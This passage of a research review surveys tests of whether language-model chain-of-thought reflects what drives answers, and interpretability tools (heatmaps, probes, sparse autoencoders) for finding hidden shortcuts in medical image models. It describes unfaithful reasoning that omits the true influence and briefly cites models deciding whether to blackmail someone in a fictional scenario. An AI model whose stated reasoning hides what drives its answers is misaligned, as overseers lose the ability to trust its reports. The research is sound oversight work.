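Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried several edits of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. They first cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

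They also introduced a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one algebra problem, the model had correctly multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

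| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning most in algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions, which it could answer without it. In logic, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on reasoning that isn't useful.

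Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden useful information. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

Later work found that much of a long chain of thought can be unnecessary. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning there shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that across 486 medical questions, removing any one reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The steps may overlap, like the facts that Afolabi and colleagues deleted one at a time from exam questions, so the answer could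 depend on the reasoning as a whole but not on any single step.

### Changing one clinical detail

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to medical images with a method called CoT-Mediate. A vision-language model first answers a question about an image and gives its reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then changes one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the size of a mass or the side of the body, and gives the answer that the edited text implies. For example, it could change "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart size is normal", which changes the implied answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" from yes to no.

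The tested model receives the edited text either as outside evidence, in a new prompt that instructs it to base its answer only on that evidence, or in place of its own reasoning, so that it only has to add the answer. The score is the share of answers that change to the one the edited text implies. Only questions where the implied answer differs from the model's answer when given its unedited reasoning in the same way are counted.

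The researchers tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. The main results come from a little over 500 questions per model, nearly all yes-or-no.

| Model | Edit given as outside evidence | Edit given as the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The first column suggests that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning, while the second suggests that it mostly follows it. On the 460 questions that counted in both conditions, 190 answers followed the edit only when it appeared as the model's own words, and 7 only when it appeared as evidence. The difference was much smaller for MedGemma, at 42 answers against 24.

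Random changes of answer can't explain these scores. When the researchers reworded the reasoning without changing a clinical fact, at most 3.3% of answers changed in any condition. The check matters because a yes-or-no question has only two answers, so a model that answered erratically would switch to the implied answer whenever it changed, and would also score well.

The high scores mean less when the reasoning nearly states the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is one sentence saying it is, changing that sentence amounts to changing the answer. More than half of the edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning concerned whether something was present or absent, and the model followed 86.0% of these when they appeared as its own words. This shows that the answer agrees with the sentence before it, which is a weak form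 of reasoning.

Both models are also small, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Larger models may behave differently, but outsiders often can't test this. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, note that the interfaces of leading commercial models don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning. A hospital using such a model could only present the edit as outside evidence, which gave a very different result for LLaVA-Med.

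### Deference to the text

A model might follow an edit because it defers to whatever text it receives. To test this, Bhowal and colleagues removed the instruction to rely only on the evidence. The share of answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9% for MedGemma, so about one-sixth of its changes came from obeying the instruction. For LLaVA-Med the share rose slightly, from 36.3% to 38.0%, which could be chance. (These shares include a few changes to an answer other than the implied one.)

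They then kept the edited text identical and changed only its label. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Label on the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma gave a student's note slightly less weight than a senior radiologist's. LLaVA-Med treated the two notes alike but changed its answer least often when the label described the text as its own finding. Bhowal and colleagues attribute all of LLaVA-Med's variation across labels to that one label, but the other labels also mattered, because the model followed each note at least 11 percentage points less often than text labeled simply "evidence".

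Telling a model that it wrote something is a poor substitute for putting the text in its reasoning. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 73.5% of the time when the edit appeared where its reasoning would go, but only 16.0% of the time when the edit was labeled as the model's own earlier finding.

### Left and right

The models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right. When the edit appeared as the model's own words, LLaVA-Med followed 5 of 29 such edits and MedGemma followed 18 of 38. When it appeared as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed 1 and MedGemma followed 10. An overall score would hide this weakness, which matters because confusing the sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

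The reason is unclear. The models may represent left and right poorly, as Bhowal and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o-mini may also have gotten some of the implied answers wrong. If a question is only about whether there is a mass, moving the mass to the other lung shouldn't change the answer. The method is designed to exclude such cases, but it relies on GPT-4o-mini to identify them, and no radiologist checked the results.

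### Why a followed edit does not rule out a shortcut

Suppose a model passes the test, so that its answer changes from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" when the tester changes "opacity in the right lower lobe" to "the lungs are clear". This does not show that the diagnosis came from the opacity rather than the hospital's marker. Bhowal and colleagues come close to claiming that it does when they write that someone who reads such a model's reasoning is "reading the thing that produced the answer".

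The conclusion holds only if the answer depends on the reasoning in ordinary use as well as in the test. This is plausible, but the edited text in the test usually contradicts the image, while the original text usually agrees with what the model infers from the image. In ordinary use, that inference might be enough to produce the same answer without any text.

The conclusion also requires that nothing besides the reasoning affected the answer, which the test can't establish. If the edit lowers the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.9 to 0.4, the answer changes, but the marker could be adding 0.2 to both probabilities.

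Finally, legitimate features must have produced the reasoning, and the argument fails here because the test doesn't check this. The marker might lead the model to describe an ambiguous shadow as an opacity, and the reported opacity might then lead it to answer "pneumonia". Editing the opacity out of the text would change the answer every time, so the model would get a perfect score even though it would have described the same lungs as clear without the marker.

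### Two paths from the marker to the answer

A marker can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. It can also affect the answer directly, whatever the model has written. A shortcut can use either path or both.

The table shows what three tests would find in pure cases. Each case starts with a film that has the marker, and the model reports an opacity and answers "pneumonia". In the last column, a real opacity caused the model to write its reasoning, and the model based its answer on that reasoning.

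| Test | Marker acts through the reasoning | Marker bypasses the reasoning | Marker has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the reasoning to say the lungs are clear | No pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Remove the marker and let the model reason again | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Remove the marker but keep the original reasoning | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |

A shortcut can affect the answer through the stated reasoning or bypass it. If it acts through the reasoning, editing the reasoning gives the same result as it would with no shortcut. Removing the marker and having the model generate new reasoning and a new answer detects both kinds. A tester who removes the marker but forgets to regenerate the reasoning will detect only a shortcut that bypasses it, and could miss one that acts through it.

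Real cases are usually mixed, and causal mediation analysis can measure how much each path contributes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to chains of thought, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used it on hints that the reasoning did not mention. For a marker, let R₀ be the reasoning the model writes without it and R₁ the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of "pneumonia" for a given film and reasoning, then

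direct effect = p(marker, R₀) − p(no marker, R₀)

indirect effect = p(no marker, R₁) − p(no marker, R₀).

Suppose p is 0.20 with neither the marker nor the reasoning it leads to, 0.25 with only the marker, 0.70 with only that reasoning, and 0.80 with both. The total effect is 0.60. The direct effect accounts for 0.05 of this and the indirect effect for 0.50, and the remaining 0.05 appears only when the marker and the reasoning occur together. The shortcut therefore acts mostly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it.

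Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects like this in three small language models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, reasoning that didn't mention it made the hinted answer more likely, even after they removed the hint from the question. The direct effect was generally larger when invented metadata gave the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when a black square, the hint most like a hospital's marker, indicated it. The judge used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, so it may have missed some.

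Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. On average across eight résumés, the sentences in the model's reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate comes from a regression rather than from editing the sentences, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the résumés.

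Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because it contributes to the answer but omits something else that influenced it. The distinction is fair but of little help to a hospital, because reasoning that leads from a reported opacity to "pneumonia" may accurately describe the last step of the diagnosis and still omit the marker that caused the model to report the opacity. Generating more explanations may not reveal the omitted influence. One model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts made little difference to whether the three small models mentioned the black square.

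Researchers can also look for the direct path inside a model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced a model's internal activations at the positions of its reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning. In some small models, this affected the answer no more than the same replacement at other positions. These models may not have used the written reasoning to produce the answer, but they could also have copied its information to other positions before the replacement.

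### When the answer ignores the edit

A model may still answer "pneumonia" after a tester edits its reasoning to say the lungs are clear, because the image shows an opacity and the model correctly rejects the false statement. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no influence on it.

Models can correct false steps in this way. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors and irrelevant text into correct reasoning from nine open models. Because the models were reasoning well, they usually still reached the right answer, often after writing "Wait" and questioning the inserted text. One model rejected a false rule about multiplying by nine and went back to the original problem.

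The effects of editing a model's reasoning are hard to compare between small and large models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Fragile Thoughts* that inserted arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and larger models' accuracy much less. Lanham and colleagues had treated a similar resistance to edits as a sign that larger models' reasoning was less faithful, but it could equally mean that larger models are better at noticing mistakes.

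CoT-Mediate requires an immediate answer, so the model can't explain why it rejects an edit. Letting it continue reasoning would be more informative. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, did this with errors in mathematics problems and separated answers where the model pointed out the error from answers where it silently returned to the right result. Larger errors affected the two differently. With GPT-4, for example, they made open corrections more common and silent ones less common. A silent return to "pneumonia" is more suspicious than one where the model writes "the image does show an opacity", because that is at least a reason a radiologist can check.

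An edit can also fail because it doesn't fit the model's way of writing. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Detection of tampering is unlikely to explain the difference, since the four open models that Napa and colleagues tested could detect edits only slightly better than chance, even after a warning.

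Bhowal and colleagues found some evidence on whether the two models checked the edits against the image. When they replaced the image with a plain gray one, the share of answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma and from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med. Something in the original image had therefore kept some answers from changing.

The models were no better at resisting edits when their original answers were right. On yes-or-no questions, with the edit presented as evidence, LLaVA-Med changed 86 of 265 right answers (32%) and 59 of 193 wrong ones (31%). MedGemma changed 172 of 374 right answers (46%) and 46 of 147 wrong ones (31%). A model that checked each edit against the image should have changed a smaller share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt told the models to rely only on the text, and some edits did not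 imply a different answer.

Either a sign of disease or a shortcut could have kept those answers in place, since a gray image removes both. A tester could separate the two by giving the model the edited reasoning twice, once with the original film and once with only the marker removed. If the model answers "pneumonia" with the marker and "no pneumonia" without it, the marker was overriding the text. If it answers "pneumonia" both times, it may be relying on the opacity or on a cue the tester hasn't removed.

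## Looking inside the model with heatmaps, probes and learned features

A counterfactual test requires a suspected cue, but examining a model's internal computation might reveal one that nobody suspected. Researchers have tried heatmaps of the image, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, and methods that break the activations into parts small enough to name.

### How to compute a heatmap

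An attribution map, or heatmap, colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the "pneumonia" score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, so its maps are coarser.

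Integrated gradients compares the image x with a blank image x′. It fades from one to the other and gives pixel i the credit

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient at pixel i along the way).

The credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images.

A plain gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas erasing a marker is a large change. If the marker has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making it slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the gradient can be near zero even though erasing the marker would reverse the answer.

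### Heatmaps of planted shortcuts

To test whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts, researchers need models that they know rely on a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

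They confirmed the reliance with a counterfactual test. They added the cue to images that a model had put in another class and counted how many moved to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% moved. A clean model had to stay below 10% for all three cues.

They then made heatmaps of images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. In each cell below, the first number is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a clean model.

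| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first number is higher in every cell but one, often by very little. So the heatmaps highlight a tag that the model relies on, but also one that it ignores. A hospital usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so a bright tag on its heatmap is only weak evidence of a shortcut. The methods did worse on the blurred background, which none of them showed reliably.

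Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It finds the direction in the activations that separates those examples from others, then checks how often a small step in that direction raises a class's score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. The second method ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. When the model relied on a cue and the input image contained it, this method returned more training images with that cue, even when the cue was the blur. But a user would have to pick an image with the cue and then notice what the returned images had in common.

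The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. When participants hadn't been told about possible cues, the median was 3 with each type of explanation, which is closer to indecision than to rejection. After a warning about possible cues, only the TCAV group rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2. People who saw influential training images also gave clean classifiers a median of 3, so the images didn't help them distinguish clean classifiers from those that relied on a cue.

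### Information that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had measured success. One of the measures compares heatmaps from a clean model and a model with a shortcut, using images without the cue. High similarity is supposed to mean that the heatmaps give no warning. Cardozo and colleagues calculated it for ideal heatmaps, designed to reveal the shortcut, and for pure noise. The results were 0.991 and 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one.

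Researchers proposed replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right half the time. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training images, and 57% to 74% with a method that extracts concepts.

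For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was almost as accurate on images without a cue from classes that had never had one. A person would see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for those images. A shortcut can therefore affect a model's explanations even for images where it plays no obvious part.

The detector is less useful to a hospital than this suggests, because it learned from 70 models that had the cue it was looking for, and somebody had to know that cue and plant it. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same cue, so they did not test whether one trained on tags and stripes could also flag a model that relied on a scanner's contrast. A detector that could do this would be far more valuable.

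### Why a heatmap over the lungs does not clear the scanner

A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not which property of those parts it used. This limitation matters most for cues that cover the whole image.

In a toy model, the score is the total brightness of 100 lung pixels. An opacity that makes ten of them brighter by 1 raises the score by 10, and so does a scanner that makes all 100 brighter by 0.1. In both cases the gradient is 1 at every lung pixel and 0 everywhere else, so the two heatmaps are identical. A radiologist who saw the lungs highlighted and the corner marker dark might reasonably conclude that the model was using the lung pixels. That would be correct, but the scanner might have caused the extra brightness in those pixels.

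In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues examined, traces of the hospital were similarly spread across the image. A heatmap centred on the lungs is therefore some evidence that the model isn't relying on the corner marker, but almost none that it isn't relying on contrast or compression.

### Comparing heatmaps from three models

A single heatmap is easier to interpret next to the heatmaps of other models. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, built a method called OSCAR on this idea. To check whether a model that detects fluid around the lung relies on the patient's sex, OSCAR uses three models:

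- the model under test
- a model that predicts the patient's sex
- a balanced model, which detects fluid but learned from data where sex does not predict it

OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. If the tested model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex. Some resemblance is innocent, because both may concentrate on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore subtracts whatever the balanced model can explain, using a partial correlation:

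ρ = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) ÷ √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)).

Here r is the correlation between two rankings, and T, S and B stand for the tested, sex-predicting and balanced models. If r_TS is 0.7, r_TB is 0.5 and r_SB is 0.4, then ρ is 0.5 ÷ 0.79, or 0.63. If r_TS were 0.2, ρ would be 0, because the balanced model would explain all of the resemblance between the tested and sex-predicting models.

Achara and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on 10,000 films where nearly every patient with fluid was a woman and nearly every patient without it was a man. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image, and fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. When they repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, the correlation became negative in balanced data. They take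 this to mean that the facial cues are in specific places, while the traces of sex in a chest X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, are spread out.

An attempt to repair the models supports this interpretation. The researchers reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR flagged and measured accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups formed by label and gender or sex.

| Images and network | Before | After |
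|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

When they shuffled the flagged regions, the first figure stayed at about 21% on average, so the location mattered. For faces, OSCAR had therefore found regions that the model relied on. With chest X-rays, turning down a few regions barely helped, as we would expect if the cue is everywhere in the image. Another possible reason, according to Achara and colleagues, is that fluid appears in different places in different patients.

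OSCAR doesn't need anyone to mark where the shortcut is, but someone must suspect that sex is the shortcut, label each example by sex and assemble balanced data. With those labels, comparing accuracy between groups would reveal the problem without OSCAR. OSCAR adds information about where the cue is, if the cue is localized.

### Decoding the hospital from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as the hospital, from a model's internal activations. If it succeeds, that information can be decoded from the activations. Achara and colleagues trained probes for the patient's sex on their ResNet50 chest X-ray models. The AUC was 0.924 for the most biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one, so probing hardly distinguished a model with a serious shortcut from one trained to avoid it.

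A small example shows why. Suppose the last layer of a model contains two numbers, z₁ for the opacity and z₂ for the hospital, and the model computes its score as

s = 2z₁ + 0 × z₂.

A probe can predict the hospital perfectly from z₂, but the score doesn't depend on z₂. If the formula were s = 2z₁ + 1.5z₂, the activations and the probe's accuracy would be the same, but changing the hospital from 0 to 1 would add 1.5 to the score. In general, if the score is w·z + b and the cue moves the activations along a direction v, then changing the cue by δ changes the score by δ(w·v). The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on w, so it can't show how much the score relies on the cue.

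Real networks can also keep a cue without using it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a bird classifier on photographs where every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. When they tested it with both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, its accuracy in the worst group was 51.6%. They then retrained it with a penalty whenever its score depended on the direction that encoded the background. Worst-group accuracy rose to at least 93%, and with some forms of the penalty the original probe could still recognize the background almost perfectly.

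### Decodable before any training

A probe's success may not reflect anything the model learned. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested this with brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. Probes predicted the site from the output of two pretrained networks and from that of an untrained network of the same design with random weights. Another probe received only the scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks.

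| What the probe received | Score for predicting the site |
|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 |
| Shrunken scan (331 of the people) | 0.95 |

A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With six sites, 0.95 means the probe was right about 96% of the time. Probes on the same networks were much worse at predicting age, sex or an autism diagnosis, with no score above 0.41.

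The site was therefore easy to identify from the scans themselves, and pretraining did not make it easier. Differences between the sites' patients don't seem to be the main reason, because at least 95% of the deep layers' site score remained after adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute.

Without the two controls, someone could easily have presented the first row as a discovery about what medical models learn. Rahbar recommends that every probing study report the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input, which takes a few hours of computing. These controls can show that the information was there before training. If a probe on the trained model clearly beat both, that would show only that training had made the cue easier to read, and the model might still not use it.

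### What happens when the direction is removed

A more direct approach is to delete the direction that encodes the hospital from the model's activations and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is a counterfactual test that doesn't require editing the image. The usual method is to train a probe to identify the hospital, remove the direction it relied on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat.

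The test assumes that the direction contains only the cue, and Rahbar's results show that this can be badly wrong. Removal reduced the site score in the last stage from 0.94 to 0.066 and did no measurable harm to predictions of sex. But when Rahbar removed the site's directions at all five stages of a network that outlines structures in the brain, the overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. For the hippocampus it fell from 0.83 to 0.004. Removing the same number of random directions left the overall overlap at 0.83. The directions that identified the site evidently also described the anatomy, so a diagnosis that changes after such a removal could have relied on the site or the anatomy.

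Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, explain how a cue and legitimate content can become entangled. They used features from eight networks and simpler baselines to classify scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets by type, such as T1 or T2, which determines how bright each tissue looks. All the features distinguished the types well within a dataset, but most did much worse on a dataset left out of training, because the direction in feature space that separated T1 from T2 scans differed from dataset to dataset. Removing the information that distinguished the datasets therefore also removed part of what distinguished the scan types.

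One study tried four methods of removing dataset information from eight sets of features. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved accuracy on new datasets, and seven significantly reduced it. Being able to decode the dataset from a model's features also did not predict failure on new datasets. The dataset was easiest to decode from 3DINO's features, with 95% accuracy, but 3DINO also had the highest accuracy on new datasets, at 72%. The dataset was almost as easy to decode from MedicalNet's features, but MedicalNet reached only 44% on new datasets. A model can therefore perform poorly at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, even when the hospital is easy to decode from its features.

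Removing a direction can also fail to reveal a cue that the model uses. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction for sex from their biased classifiers, the classifiers performed as before, even though the differences between groups indicated that they relied on something related to sex.

Fel and colleagues found one way this can happen. They used a standard method to erase the background from a middle layer of the bird classifier while training it. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still had more than 0.98, and two layers later linear probes worked again. The method had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still varied differently around those averages. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 for land and +3 or −3 for water, each equally often. Both averages are 0 and the AUC is 0.5, but the squares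 are 1 and 9. A later layer that computes something like a square can recover the background completely.

The choice of direction also matters. A probe is trained to find the direction that best detects the cue, which may differ from the direction in which the cue moves the activations. When Fel and colleagues penalized the bird classifier for using the probe's direction, worst-group accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 90% when they used the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds.

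### An attention head that points at the corner

Some researchers look for the particular component that handles a cue. In a vision transformer, a common type of image model, attention heads determine how much information each part of the image passes to the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of one such model for any that concentrated on a small spot far from the centre. On a film with text in the top left corner, the head that stood out gave 34.6% of its attention to one of the image's 196 patches and almost none to the lungs.

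This head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre on 123 of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and 158 of 200 from the NIH collection. The researchers then erased the corner text and filled the gap with a realistic texture, because a plain grey patch had itself attracted the head's attention in an earlier attempt. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on films where the head had favoured the corner, and stayed the same on the others. The text therefore drew the head's attention, but the model had learned from ordinary photographs and had never been trained to diagnose anything, so this was probably a general tendency to respond to small areas of high contrast.

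To see whether the head affects diagnoses, researchers switched it off in a version of the model trained on chest X-rays. They also switched off three suspicious heads together. The table gives the share of diagnoses that changed.

| Heads switched off | Films where the head favoured the corner | Other films |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

If the classifier used these heads to read the corner text, the first column would be higher. It was slightly lower in both rows, though neither difference was statistically significant. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores the text in many places, so other heads make up for the missing ones, and that testing a model's outputs can't detect this kind of shortcut.

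That may be true, but the same numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't rely on the text. The experiment with erased text can't distinguish between the two explanations because it measured attention instead of diagnoses. Running the diagnostic model on the same 200 films with and without the text would help, since erasing the text removes it from every head at once. If the diagnoses changed, the redundancy explanation would be much more convincing. If they didn't, the head would be another case of a model detecting a cue it doesn't use.

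### Finding the drain without asking about drains

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each set of activations z as a sum of only a few:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f values equal to zero.

Each d is a learned direction, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. Ideally, one feature will respond to ribs, another to a tube, and so on.

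Fel and colleagues used this method to look for shortcuts in a classifier for collapsed lungs. Its training set contained 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 with neither, so a drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier was a linear model on top of a fixed image encoder. The sparse autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of X-rays.

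A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then examined the five X-rays on which each feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted. It wrote a short description of each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung. One version of the instructions explained that every sick patient in the training data had a drain, while the other didn't mention drains.

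Even without that hint, the language model gave 9 out of 10 to a feature it described as an "oblique chest drain". It also flagged heart-monitor leads, text along the top border and the black padding at the edge of the image. It gave 38 features at least 8 points. The version given the hint about drains selected 24 features as tubes or drains, 18 of which were also among the 38.

The researchers used the flagged features to sort films by whether they seemed to have the cues, and calculated the directions in which the two groups differed. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for the original classifier and 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Several versions trained with the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced classifier. This is better evidence than the descriptions alone, because reducing the influence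 of the flagged features changed the diagnoses in the expected way.

The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so each patient accounts for 4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error around 56% is roughly 19 points either way. The procedure also still relied on drain labels. The 600 films that the researchers sorted came from a set they had balanced using those labels, and they chose the settings by accuracy on groups defined by drains. A hospital where every collapsed lung came with a drain would have neither the balanced set nor those groups. The experiment shows that a language model can recognize a drain feature without being told to look for one, but a hospital could not yet run the whole procedure without knowing about drains.

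### Who names the features

In that study, a language model named the features, and its names could be wrong. For example, if a feature responds to the contrast of portable X-rays, but the five example films all happen to show a chest drain as well, the model could reasonably but wrongly label the feature "chest drain".

Fel and colleagues could check their result against real drain labels. The eight directions they derived from the flagged features captured almost all of the direction that separates films with and without drains (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete). Eight random directions would capture about 0.1. This confirms that the flagged features as a group contained information about drains, but it doesn't verify the name given to any single feature. The check also requires labels for the cue, which would be missing if nobody suspected it.

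*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that doesn't need such labels. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two image models for CT and MRI scans. The vision-language model MedGemma then described 100 features from each model, using example images and information such as the scan type and body part. For each feature, a separate run of MedGemma was given the same images and five descriptions, the feature's own and four from other features, and had to choose the best fit. It chose the feature's own description for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

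This catches descriptions that don't fit the images. It would not catch the false "chest drain", because the drain is in all five pictures. The same model also wrote and judged the descriptions, so it may make the same mistakes in both roles. The researchers had chosen the 100 features that looked most coherent, and they name expert evaluation as a key next step.

A stronger check would be to erase the drain from the image. If the feature stays as active as before, the name is wrong. A tester could also look for films where a drain is present but the feature is inactive, or where the feature is active without a drain. A feature that responds to image compression may have no good name, and a language model asked for a short phrase is likely to describe whatever is visible in the image.

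Even when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations accurately, its features may not be meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a network with random weights, and the best one reproduced 91.5% of the variation in the network's activations. But a classifier using those features recognized anatomy poorly, with an AUC of no more than 0.651.

### Classifiers and models that write

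Most of these tools have been tested only on models that output no reasoning. The heatmap experiments, OSCAR, the attention-head study and the search for drain features used image classifiers. Rahbar, Luu and Tuchinov, and Wesp and colleagues examined networks that turn images into features.

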